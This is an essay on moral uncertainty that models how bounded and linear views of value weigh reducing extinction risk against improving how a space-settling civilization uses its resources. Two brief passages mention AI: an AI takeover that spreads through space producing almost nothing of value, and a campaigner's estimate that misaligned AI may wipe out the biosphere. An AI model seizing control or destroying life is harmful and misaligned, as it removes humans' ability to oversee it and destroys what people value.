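# When linear value decides between cosmic futures: moral uncertainty, survival and the use of resources

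## Bounded value, linear value and a mixture of the two

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is good or right. A person can know exactly what two policies would bring about and still not know which result is better. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces the problem with small cases, such as whether to spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets against malaria. People can also be uncertain about how value behaves at the large scales possible in the very distant future. If people settle billions of galaxies, the result might be billions of times better than a good society around one star, or only somewhat better.

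Two decisions illustrate how bounded and linear value differ. In the first, a government chooses how much to spend on lowering the risk of human extinction. In the second, much later, survival is secure, the settlement of the galaxies is under way, and people choose between two civilizations. Both would span the same stars and be full of people glad to be alive, but one would get a hundred times as much good out of each star. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling, and that a flourishing civilization soon comes near it, will care a great deal about extinction but hardly at all about which civilization is chosen. Someone who thinks value keeps growing with each star put to good use will care about both decisions. A person who partly believes both views needs a way to combine them, and the view that dominates the combination may differ between the two decisions.

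### What the two views hold

On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, without a ceiling. The most familiar example is the Total View in population ethics, which values an outcome by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, past, present or future (Greaves and Ord, *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, 2017). Its appeal is that each good life counts equally, so a happy life in one galaxy is worth no less because another galaxy already holds a trillion happy lives. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the idea in terms of resources. If the future is divided into large enough parcels of matter, space and time, then on a linear view each parcel adds its own value whatever the others contain.

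The Total View has a drawback that philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that, for any population of very well-off people, some far larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

On a bounded view, the good that civilization can add has a ceiling. The main motive for holding one is a dislike of wild gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia, a flourishing and just society confined to our solar system. It has a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like so long as they harm no one; war has gone, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Now compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble: a 0.001% chance of a future about as good as civilization could ever reach, and extinction otherwise. On a linear view the gamble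 is vastly better, because the reachable universe is so much bigger than one solar system. A low enough ceiling reverses the verdict. If common-sense utopia already gets half way to the ceiling, no prize can make up for a 99.999% chance of losing everything. (Defenders of the linear view have another way out. As Forethought notes, a person can judge the gamble better in terms of value and still hold that taking it would be wrong.)

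Limiting how much value population size alone can add also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion in the cases that trouble people most, and population ethics has long included value functions of this shape. On the "variable value" views that Greaves and Ord examine, a population's value is its average well-being multiplied by a function of its size that rises ever more slowly towards a limit.

It matters what the ceiling applies to. Suppose it applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may hold a vast number of other civilizations. Our civilization then makes only a tiny difference to the total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a tiny stretch. For example, suppose other civilizations supply 10³⁰ star systems' worth of good, and value is T/(T + 1), where T is the total in star systems' worth. If our civilization adds another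 10²², the last of them adds about two parts in a hundred million less value than the first. In practice, nobody could distinguish this from a linear view.

So a bounded view that is a real alternative to the linear one must put the ceiling on the difference our own civilization makes, and low enough that civilization can come near it with the resources in reach. From here on, "bounded view" means a view of this kind. Forethought points out that such views have the drawback of violating stochastic dominance. A person who holds one can prefer an option even though the alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

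### Credence, scale and weight

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. The standard proposal for acting on divided credences is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the facts and to rank options by expected value. An option's expected value is the average of the values it has on the different views, each multiplied by the person's credence in that view. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule for views that assign quantities of value which a person can compare from one view to the next. (Views on which some futures are simply incomparable need other treatment.)

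Greaves and Ord illustrate this reasoning with a cyclist who locks a bicycle outside the office, although theft on any given day is unlikely, because locking it is so much less trouble than losing it. In the same way, a moral view that someone thinks improbable can settle a choice if a lot is at stake on that view and very little on its rivals.

If one instead acts on whichever view one finds most likely, the answer depends on how finely one divides the views. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. She would act on utilitarianism despite being 98% sure that it is false. Bounded views raise the same problem because a ceiling on value can have endlessly many heights and shapes. Someone almost certain that value is bounded could still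 find a linear view more likely than any single bounded one.

However, averaging values across moral views requires a common scale, which credences do not provide. Greaves and Ord show this with two small populations. Population A has 4 people with an average well-being of 50, a total of 200. Population B has 16 people with an average of 25, a total of 400. Suppose someone has equal credence in the Total View and the Average View, on which only the average counts. B is better by 200 on the Total View and worse by 25 on the Average View, so B leads by 87.5 when the two are weighted equally. But the Average View does not fix the size of its unit. Multiplying its values by a million, to 50 million and 25 million, leaves all its judgements unchanged, yet A then leads by about 12.5 million.

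A person must therefore multiply each view's values by some factor before averaging them. To choose the factor, the person must be able to compare a gain on one view with a gain on the other, but need not compare absolute levels.

The factor reflects a real difference between views. MacAskill and colleagues argue that two views can agree on every ranking, and on every ratio between differences in value, while more is at stake on one than on the other. Their example is Sophie, who used to think that her family and friends mattered more than strangers and now thinks that everyone matters equally. She may have decided that her friends matter only as much as she had thought strangers did. Or she may have decided that strangers matter as much as she always thought her friends did, in which case everything she does for a stranger counts for more. They call the second, more demanding view an amplified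 version of the first.

Each view's weight, a for the bounded view and b for the linear view, is credence in that view multiplied by the factor that puts its values on the common scale. A person who is 90% confident that value is bounded therefore need not have an a nine times as large as b. Philosophers disagree about how to choose the factor, and it can determine whether a safe, modest future is better than a gamble on a great one. In other choices, the stakes on the two views differ so much that any factor a person could take seriously gives the same result.

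This lopsidedness worries some people because it seems to let the view that assigns the largest values outweigh the others. Greaves and Ord prove something close to this for the case of adding one person to a large population, where that person's life is good but below the average. On the Total View, the addition is worth that person's well-being, however many people there are already. On the Average View it is a loss, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows, and on the variable value views the difference also shrinks towards zero. So for any credence in the Total View above zero, and any fixed scale, there is a population size beyond which expected value favours the addition. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to give up on expected value.

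MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would accept the same complaint about a factual hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility outweighed everything else in the decision, but this was no reason to think the end of the planet would be any less bad. The reply seems right for someone with a substantial credence in a linear view, say a third. It is weaker for someone whose credence is one in a trillion. MacAskill and colleagues concede a problem in that case, but they see it as a problem for decision theory in general, because maximizing expected value can mean pursuing outcomes that are almost certain not to happen.

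### A simple model

Let g be the good that a civilization produces, measured in units of one well-run star system. Common-sense utopia has g = 1. A civilization spread across a million star systems has g = 10⁶ if it runs them all well, and less if it does not.

The upper end comes from cosmology. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth now could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away at today's distances, because the space between galaxies is expanding ever faster. He multiplies the volume of that sphere by an estimated density of galaxies to get 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. They hold between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and 10²² is a reasonable middle figure. Richard Gott and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe*, estimate that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, towards the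 bottom of that range.

These limits assume travel at the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, Ord notes, civilization would reach only a thousandth as much matter. He also assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it doesn't, the limits would need to be recalculated. An error of a factor of ten in the number of stars has little effect on the arguments that use it, because the cases they compare differ by many more powers of ten.

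The moral mixture is the single measure of value that results from adding the two views' values, each multiplied by its weight:

V = a · g/(g + 1) + b · g/10²²

The part with a in front is the bounded term and the part with b is the linear term. Before weighting, they take these values:

| Good produced (g) | A future that would fit | Bounded: g/(g + 1) | Linear: g/10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extinction | 0 | 0 |
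| 1 | Common-sense utopia | 0.5 | 10⁻²² |
| 10⁶ | A million well-run star systems | 0.999999 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | All the stars in reach, each yielding a hundredth of what it could | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 |
| 10²² | All the stars in reach, all well run | 1 − 10⁻²² | 1 |

At a million star systems, the bounded term is saturated, meaning it is so close to its ceiling that further good adds almost nothing. The rest of the reachable universe could raise it by only a millionth. The linear term, however, is still a tiny fraction of what it could be.

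Forethought measures the value of futures on a scale from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best feasible future. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for civilization. A future worth 0.6 is as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction.

The model fits this scale if a and b add up to 1 and if we simplify by treating the best feasible future as one in which every reachable star system is well run. With equal weights, the value of common-sense utopia is then 0.25, and that of a million well-run star systems is 0.5. After that, V hardly rises until civilization is putting a sizeable fraction of the reachable universe to good use.

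A bounded view need not use g/(g + 1) exactly. In one illustration, Forethought puts common-sense utopia at 0.8 on a bounded view, which g/(g + 0.25) would give. Some bounded functions flatten much faster. For example, 1 − e⁻ᵍ is within about 2 × 10⁻²² of its ceiling at only fifty star systems. Others flatten much more slowly. The function 1 − 1/(1 + ln(1 + g)) also has a ceiling of 1, but it rises from 0.979 at g = 10²⁰ to 0.981 at g = 10²². That gain of about 0.002 is far larger than the gain of about 10⁻²⁰ under g/(g + 1) over the same range.

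### Differences decide

Which part of the mixture settles a choice between two options depends on how much each term contributes. A term's contribution is the difference in its value between the options, multiplied by its weight. If the two contributions have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines which option is better. If they have the same sign, the one with the larger absolute value accounts for most of the difference between the options.

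The choice depends on how much each term differs between the options, not on how large the term is. In a choice between two vast civilizations, the bounded term may well be the larger part of V, but it is almost equal on both sides and so nearly cancels. For the two civilizations from the beginning, with g at 10²⁰ and 10²², the linear term differs by 0.99 and the bounded term by about 10⁻²⁰. For the bounded term to affect the choice as much as the linear term, a would have to be about 10²⁰ times b.

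Between extinction and the better of the two civilizations, both terms differ by practically 1, so the weights alone determine which matters more. Between extinction and the worse one, the bounded term still differs by practically 1, but the linear term differs by only 0.01. Between extinction and common-sense utopia, the bounded term differs by 0.5 and the linear term by 10⁻²², so the linear term is negligible. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point multiplies both differences by 0.01, so their ratio stays the same.

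A little algebra shows where the changeover comes. For two amounts of good g₁ and g₂, the bounded term differs by (g₂ − g₁)/((g₁ + 1)(g₂ + 1)) and the linear term by (g₂ − g₁)/10²². The factor g₂ − g₁ is common to both, so the bounded product is larger exactly when

a · 10²² > b · (g₁ + 1)(g₂ + 1)

With equal weights and two futures of similar size, the linear term starts to outweigh the bounded term at about 10¹¹ star systems, roughly half the stars in the Milky Way. If a is a million times b, this happens at about 10¹⁴, or some five hundred galaxies out of 20 billion. Within this model, then, the linear term decides choices between civilizations that span a large part of the reachable universe, even with extreme weights. With the slow logarithmic function and equal weights, the linear term outweighs the bounded term by a factor of only about 520 in the choice between 10²⁰ and 10²² star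 systems, so the bounded term would decide for someone whose a was a thousand times her b. The result therefore depends much more on how fast the bounded function flattens than on the exact number of stars.

Both terms rise with g, so they rank any two certain amounts of good the same way. Their rankings can differ when producing more good requires accepting something else, such as a risk of extinction, or when the two views differ over what counts as good.

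The two opening decisions represent two kinds of choice. A survival choice changes the chance that civilization survives. A use choice is between futures that all reach cosmic scale but differ in value per unit of resource, which is how much good they get out of a fixed quantity of matter and energy. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, draws a similar distinction between Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction, and Flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we avoid them. In his illustration, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would then gain 20% of 10%, or 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% of 90%, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

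Those figures suit a linear view. If the surviving future is a civilization with g = 10²¹, a tenth of the maximum, the bounded view values it at practically 1, so improving it gains almost nothing, while making survival certain gains 0.2. In a mixture with equal weights, making survival certain gains 0.11 and perfecting the future gains 0.36, so MacAskill's factor of 36 falls to a little over 3. The bounded term supplies 0.10 of the 0.11, and the linear term supplies practically all of the 0.36.

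## Survival or extinction

The value of preventing extinction depends on what would happen instead. If the survivors build a lasting common-sense utopia but never leave the solar system, the linear term is negligible in the simple model.

Now suppose the survivors settle every star in reach but get only a tenth of the possible good out of each. Compared with extinction, the bounded term is then higher by practically 1 and the linear term by 0.1, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.01a plus 0.001b. The bounded term still contributes more unless b is over ten times a, but the linear term is no longer negligible.

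A one-star utopia is hardly better than extinction on the linear view but not on the other, so the two views differ on which outcomes count as catastrophes. This affects MacAskill's comparison between Surviving and Flourishing.

### The model behind the factor of 36

MacAskill and the economist Phil Trammell derive that comparison in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They start from the expected value of the future, which is the chance of surviving the century times the expected value if we do, plus the chance of not surviving times the expected value if we don't. If failing to survive means a future worth about nothing, the second product is about zero and can be ignored.

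They then split the first product according to whether civilization also survives later centuries, for something like the next billion years. They assume that a civilization that dies out in the meantime achieves almost nothing compared with one that lasts. They also assume that nobody today can change the chance of surviving those later centuries. That chance then multiplies the value of every option equally, so it can be left out of the comparison. What remains is

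expected value = S × F

where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the expected value of the future if civilization survives both now and later.

Few catastrophes would leave a future worth exactly zero, so the model needs a cutoff. Forethought counts civilization as not surviving if something makes it nearly certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. This covers extinction and a takeover by AI systems that spread through space but produce almost nothing of value.

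MacAskill's factor of 36 comes from setting S at 0.8 and F at 0.1. It also holds for partial progress, if progress means removing the same fraction of each shortfall. Raising S by one percentage point gains 0.001 and raising F by one gains 0.008, so the ratio on that measure is only 8. Forethought prefers to compare equal fractions of the shortfalls, which gives ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 across its range of reasonable values for S and F. Its own rough estimate is 100.

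The argument needs survival to be fairly likely. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites a forecast of about 4% for extinction this century from the prediction site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of unusually accurate forecasters, and 16% from Ord for existential catastrophe of every kind. It concedes that the argument fails for people who expect catastrophe. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online debate, the campaigner Greg Colbourn estimated that without a global moratorium, there is about a 90% risk that misaligned AI wipes out the biosphere this century. If S and F were both 0.1, securing survival and perfecting the future would each add 0.09 in value, even on a purely linear view.

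### Adding the bounded view

To see what a bounded view changes, suppose that a and b add up to 1 and that every surviving future is large enough to be saturated. S is still 0.8, and the linear value of a surviving future is still 0.1.

A surviving future is worth a × 1 + b × 0.1 in the mixture. Since a is 1 − b, this comes to 1 − 0.9b. Securing survival adds 0.2 to the chance of getting it, a gain of

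0.2 × (1 − 0.9b) = 0.2 − 0.18b

Perfecting the future raises its value from 1 − 0.9b to 1, but only in the 80% of cases where civilization survives, so the gain is

0.8 × 0.9b = 0.72b

The two gains are equal when 0.9b = 0.2, which makes b about 0.22.

| Weight on the linear view (b) | Gain from securing survival | Gain from perfecting the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
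| 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.072 |
| 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.007 |

At b = 0.1, survival comes first by a factor of about 2.5, because a surviving future is now worth 0.91 of the best feasible one. That leaves less room to improve such a future than to improve the 80% chance of survival. MacAskill made the same point in Tremlett's symposium when he said that an upper bound on value is the easiest way to make a near-optimal future very likely if we survive.

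For other values of S and F, the two gains are equal at b = (1 − S)/(1 − F). With S at 0.65 and F at 0.5, the break-even weight is 0.7, so even someone who leans towards the linear view should put survival first. With S at 0.99 and F at 0.01, the break-even weight is about 0.01. A person who thinks extinction unlikely and expects the future to waste nearly all its potential therefore needs to give the linear view very little weight to care more about how civilization uses its resources than about survival.

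The result also depends on how we measure progress. If we compare raising S by one percentage point with raising F by the same amount, the gains are 0.01 × (1 − 0.9b) and 0.008b respectively, and the break-even weight rises to 0.59.

### Which futures count as surviving

The comparison between securing survival and improving the future depends heavily on the assumption that every surviving future is saturated. If survivors were instead confined to a common-sense utopia around the Sun, their future would be worth 0.45 with b at 0.1. Securing survival would gain 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.09, while turning the one-star utopia into the best feasible future would gain 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44. Most of the 0.44 comes from the bounded term, so even someone who gives the linear view no weight would have more to gain from improving the future than from securing survival. Getting past the first few stars matters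 most, since ten well-run star systems already bring the bounded term to 0.91.

Forethought's cutoff for survival causes a different problem. A future worth 0.0005 on the linear view falls below the cutoff and counts as a failure to survive. But in the simple model it contains as much good as 5 × 10¹⁸ well-run star systems, and on the bounded view it is practically perfect. The 20% chance of not surviving may include such futures. If they made up half of that 20% and extinction made up the other half, securing survival would gain 0.1a + 0.02b, and the break-even weight would fall from 0.22 to 0.125.

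Forethought gives a further reason to lower the risk estimate. It thinks that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, one of them would more likely than not evolve intelligence and build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth will stay habitable. If the whole 20% risk came from such pandemics and a successor had an even chance of arising, S would be 0.9 and the break-even weight about 0.11. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen was more doubtful. He found it plausible that evolution does not tend towards cumulative technological culture, in which case humans would be very unlikely to be replaced.

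Forethought also argues that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk still averages 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected value of its future is only 1.9%. On the linear view, saving that world is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests.

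In the mixture, this discount almost disappears, because both futures are saturated. With b at 0.1, the saved future is worth 0.902 instead of 0.91. The break-even weight stays at 0.22, because the link between risk and waste lowers the gain from perfecting the future by exactly as much as the gain from securing survival. All of this assumes that the badly run world is only wasteful. If it is full of suffering, saving it may be worth far less.

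These calculations compare the sizes of two problems, but the larger problem is not always the better one to work on. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is ten to a hundred times as neglected as Surviving, because most people badly want to avoid dying but few worry about subtle moral mistakes in the distant future. If so, and if progress on both were equally easy, an extra dollar would do more good for Flourishing even at b = 0.1, where Surviving is the larger problem by a factor of 2.5.

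Progress on preventing extinction and progress on improving the future may well not be equally easy, and Forethought sees the assumption that they are as the weakest part of its case. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas later events could undo an improvement in values or institutions. MacAskill replied that some lasting lock-in of institutions this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely.

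### When large numbers take over

So far b has been between 0 and 1, and the bounded view has had a fair chance of deciding the survival choice. Greaves and Ord's work on population ethics challenges this. Their result about adding a single person, described earlier, has a counterpart for extinction.

Greaves and Ord consider a society that can slightly improve the lives of everyone now alive, but at a small risk that no later generation will exist. As the possible future population grows and everything else stays the same, the expected loss from taking the risk grows without limit on the Total View. On views that favour taking the risk, such as the view that only past and present people matter morally, the advantage of taking it never exceeds some fixed amount. So for any credence in the Total View above zero, and any fixed common scale for comparing the views, avoiding the risk has the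 higher expected value once the possible future population is large enough.

The space settlement case is similar. People at some future time can accept a lower standard of living to found civilizations on other planets. On the Total View, each new settlement adds the same amount of value, while the objection from views that oppose settling again stays within a limit, so the Total View determines the choice if there are enough settlements.

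To avoid being outweighed by the Total View, a rival view would have to favour the risk of extinction more and more strongly, without limit, as the number of threatened future people grew. Greaves and Ord doubt that any plausible views do this except critical-level views. On these views, a new life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds a set level, and a life below that level makes the world worse even if it is worth living. Like the Total View, which sets the level at zero, critical-level views put no limit on the total value or disvalue that additional lives can contribute.

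Credence in several critical-level views has the same effect as credence in a single view whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with level α amount to 50% in a view with level α/5. With large numbers of future people, this favours survival if their lives would be above the averaged level and extinction if they would be below it. Greaves and Ord think future lives would probably be above that level. The linear term in the simple model also depends on this assumption, since it always rises with g.

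### Are the real numbers large enough?

A proof about what happens as populations grow towards infinity might be irrelevant to actual decisions, so Greaves and Ord try realistic figures. They compare the Total View with a view on which only the well-being of existing people counts, and assume that a given benefit to an existing person has the same value on both views.

The extinction example assumes that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people in each century, each living for a hundred years. That is ten thousand future generations the size of the present one. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. On the Total View, the expected benefit is a tenth of a generation's well-being and the loss is a thousandth, so the net gain is 99 times the loss. On the rival view,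 there is a loss and no benefit. Weighing the two views by credence therefore favours the sacrifice if credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of credence in its rival.

The margin is far wider for settlement. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of the Earth's population on each planet and half its quality of life. Together, the settlements would be worth ten million times the lifetime well-being of the present generation. People would give up 10% of their quality of life for a hundred years to start the process. The advantage of settling under the Total View is then a hundred million times the advantage of not settling under the rival view. Even with only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each, the ratio would be about 50.

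The figures are speculative, as Greaves and Ord say, but they show that a million years on Earth is enough to give a view with modest credence a large influence on the decision, even without cosmic distances.

These examples do not, however, settle what happens between a linear view and a bounded one. The rival view in the examples gives no weight to future people, so it opposes any sacrifice for their sake. The bounded view does value the future and, like the linear view, prefers survival to extinction. Which of these two views accounts for most of the value of surviving depends on the scale.

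Suppose a person thinks that the two views agree about the value of small amounts of good. In the simple model, the bounded term g/(g + 1) initially rises at a rate of 1 per star system's worth of good. To match that rate, the linear term must be g instead of g/10²². A cosmic civilization that achieves a tenth of the linear optimum is then worth 1 on the bounded view and 10²¹ on the linear view. Even if the person's credence in the linear view is only a billionth of her credence in the bounded view, the linear term accounts for practically all the value of survival.

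This is consistent with the break-even weight of 0.22 because the two calculations use different scales. Greaves and Ord's proof requires a scale that stays fixed as the population grows, while the simple model sets the linear value of the best feasible future at 1, however large that future is. If b stays the same when astronomers discover more reachable galaxies, each star system counts for less on the linear view. How to choose the scale is a separate question, and it matters most for gambles between a modest future and a great one. Greaves and Ord also find that when the scale gives each view equal influence, the Total View takes over much less easily, and only on some versions of such a scale.

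The table shows how large b must be, relative to a, before the linear term contributes more.

| Choice | Difference in bounded term | Difference in linear term | Linear term contributes more if b/a is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or common-sense utopia | 0.5 | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Extinction or all reachable stars, used a tenth as well as possible | about 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| All reachable stars, used a tenth as well as possible or perfectly | about 9 × 10⁻²² | 0.9 | 10⁻²¹ |

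If b/a lies between 10⁻²¹ and 10, the bounded term determines whether a cosmic civilization is worth saving, and the linear term determines how it should use its resources. Outside that range, one term determines both choices. The difference between survival choices and use choices is therefore a matter of degree, though the range spans 22 powers of ten.

If the two views are scaled to match for small amounts of good, b/a is 10²² times the ratio of the person's credences, so it exceeds 10 for any credence in the linear view that people would ordinarily mention. The linear term then determines both choices, and the factor of 36 applies again.

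### Views that become linear in a large world

Greaves and Ord keep the views separate and show that one outweighs the others. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reach a related conclusion without appealing to moral uncertainty. They show that when the world contains a large enough background population (individuals whom the choice does not affect), several views that do not simply add up the value of each life behave as if they did.

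One example starts with a world of 10¹⁰ people, all at well-being 1. One option raises everyone to 2, and another adds some number of new people at 1.5. On the Average View, the first option is better however many people the second adds, because adding them can never bring the average above 1.5.

With a background population of 10¹⁵ individuals at well-being 1, raising the original people to 2 lifts the average by about 0.00001. Adding 10¹² new people at 1.5 lifts it by about 0.0005, fifty times as much. As the background grows, the Average View's rankings approach those of a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average well-being.

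The real background population includes everyone who has lived and, on many views, other animals too. Tarsney and Thomas note that at any time in its recent history, the Earth has held billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates, and quintillions of insects and other animals. They conclude that this background is large enough to make avoiding existential catastrophe substantially more important on the Average View and, more tentatively, on variable value views.

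This means that some of a person's credence in apparently non-linear views may belong on the linear side of the mixture. It does not affect a ceiling on the difference our own civilization makes, because that calculation does not depend on the size of the background.

### Whether this discredits the method

Some readers will conclude that a method which lets an unlikely view determine the decision in this way must be wrong. Greaves and Ord agree that this is sometimes the right response. Someone who is almost certain that setting cats on fire for fun is terrible should not be led to do it by a tiny credence that it is wonderful. They also discuss Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises any finite reward you name in return. However unlikely he is to be telling the truth, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the reward is large enough.

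But people also insure their homes, even though the chance that they will ever claim is well under 1%, and expected value explains why this is sensible. Greaves and Ord think the extinction and settlement cases are more like insurance. They argue that, given the state of the debate in population ethics, an honest enquirer should have a credence of at least about 1% in the Total View and other critical-level views. The advice in these cases is also not repugnant, since most people already think extinction would be very bad and few have strong feelings against settling space.

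They are less comfortable with another result. For any population of very well-off people, the method ranks some much larger population higher, even though all its lives are barely above the averaged critical level. This holds at any credence above zero, and looks much more like the mugging. They take it as a reason to repair the method for extreme cases, not to abandon it, just as the mugging is no reason to cancel one's insurance. But they also say that rejecting the method would not be unreasonable.

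The comparison with insurance is convincing for the extinction example, where the Total View needs about 1% of its rival's credence to prevail. It is less convincing when the reachable universe is at stake and the two views are scaled to assign the same value to small amounts of good. The linear view could then decide the survival choice at a credence of one in a billion billion, and a defence that relies on a credence of at least 1% does not support that.

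A repair may also be hard to find. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) doubts that solutions designed for ordinary gambles carry over to moral uncertainty. One such solution is to set a ceiling on how much can be at stake. A person can perhaps adopt a ceiling for her own preferences, but she cannot impose one on every moral theory she takes seriously, because some of those theories deny that there is one. In the mixture, imposing a ceiling would amount to replacing the linear view with a second bounded one. Another solution is to rescale the theories statistically so that none has systematically more at stake than the rest. Baker objects that the method then stops responding to how much is at stake, although doing so was its main attraction.

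Other proposals do not average across moral theories. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* treats a decision as a negotiation between parts of a person, each committed to a different theory. This makes it somewhat harder for an improbable theory with high stakes to determine the decision, but the paper still tentatively concludes that maximizing expected value is preferable. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the idea that a donor could split her money among charities in proportion to her credence in the theories that recommend each one.

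A donor with 90% credence in the bounded view and 10% in the linear view could divide her money in the same proportions, giving nine tenths to preventing extinction and one tenth to improving the future that follows. If value per dollar stayed roughly constant over the amount she had to give, then to maximize expected value she would give all of it to one or the other, and which one could depend on the scale she chose for comparing the two views.

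## The same galaxies, used well or badly

Suppose that survival is certain and that two civilizations are possible. Both would settle all 10²² star systems within reach, and neither would contain suffering or anything else of negative value. The wasteful one would get 1% of the best possible value out of each unit of matter and energy, while the efficient one would get 50%.

The wasteful civilization produces 10²⁰ star systems' worth of good, and the efficient one produces 5 × 10²¹. The bounded function g/(g + 1) falls short of its ceiling by 1/(g + 1), which is 10⁻²⁰ for the wasteful civilization and 2 × 10⁻²² for the efficient one, so the bounded term differs by about 10⁻²⁰. The linear term differs by 0.49, since it is 0.01 for the wasteful civilization and 0.5 for the efficient one.

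The bounded term would contribute more than the linear term only if a were more than 5 × 10¹⁹ times b. Even if a were a billion times b, the linear term would contribute 50 billion times as much as the bounded one.

With the function 1 − e⁻ᵍ, which flattens exponentially, the bounded term differs between the two civilizations by about e to the power of −10²⁰. As a decimal, that number has some 43 billion billion zeros before the first other digit. A weight large enough to make up for it would have too many digits for anyone to write out. The slow logarithmic function from the simple model is the exception, because it differs by about 0.0016. Making a only 300 times as large as b would then be enough.

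The size of the gap between the civilizations hardly affects which term contributes more. If one achieved 99% of the best possible value and the other 100%, the linear term would differ by only 0.01, but the bounded term would differ by about 10⁻²⁴, so a would have to be 10²² times b for the two terms to contribute equally.

The result depends on how much good the worse civilization produces. Suppose it spans every reachable star but gets only one part in 10²² of the possible value from each. It then produces no more good than common-sense utopia, and both terms differ by about 0.5. On the bounded view, choosing the efficient civilization would matter about half as much as preventing extinction. If the worse civilization instead gets one part in 10¹², the bounded term is saturated again, and a would have to be five billion times b.

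### Why uses might differ so much

A civilization could waste 99% of its potential without anyone in it noticing. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with theories of well-being. Hedonists think that only the quality of experience makes a life go well, while objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today the two theories usually agree in practice, since money, education and health are good for people on both. But a civilization able to design new minds could fill galaxies with beings that feel constant bliss and have no friendships, understanding or freedom. An objective-list theorist might think this future had lost almost everything of value. A hedonist might think the same of a future full of scholarship and friendship, because its resources could have supported far more bliss.

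Such disagreements divide the linear side of the mixture. Suppose 60% of b belongs to a hedonist linear view and 40% to an objective-list one, and the ideal future under each view is worth 0.01 under the other. The hedonist future is then worth 0.604b and the objective-list future 0.406b. The difference is a fifth of what it would be if all of b belonged to one view, but it is still far larger than anything the bounded term can contribute. So even when the linear term decides, a person may be far from sure which future is better.

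Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more generally that large gaps are likely. They think value per unit of resource probably has a fat-tailed distribution, with mostly modest values and a few extremely large ones. On a linear view, parcels of resources add value independently, so some arrangement of matter and energy must give the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as often as resources allow. The arrangement might be as big as a planet or as small as a sugar cube. If very few arrangements are even half as good, a civilization that doesn't choose one of them will fall well short of the best future.

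Part of their evidence is analogy. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat tails, and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes seems to have one too. These comparisons are fairly weak. Fortunes and cities grow by compounding, because money earns more money and large cities attract newcomers. But no such process generates the possible uses of a star. Health programmes are a closer match because they concern value for money. But some do better than others because they save or improve more ordinary lives, which is little evidence of how good the best possible lives could be.

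The other evidence concerns extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, but they add that the two had very similar brains and that nobody knows what other kinds of mind could feel.

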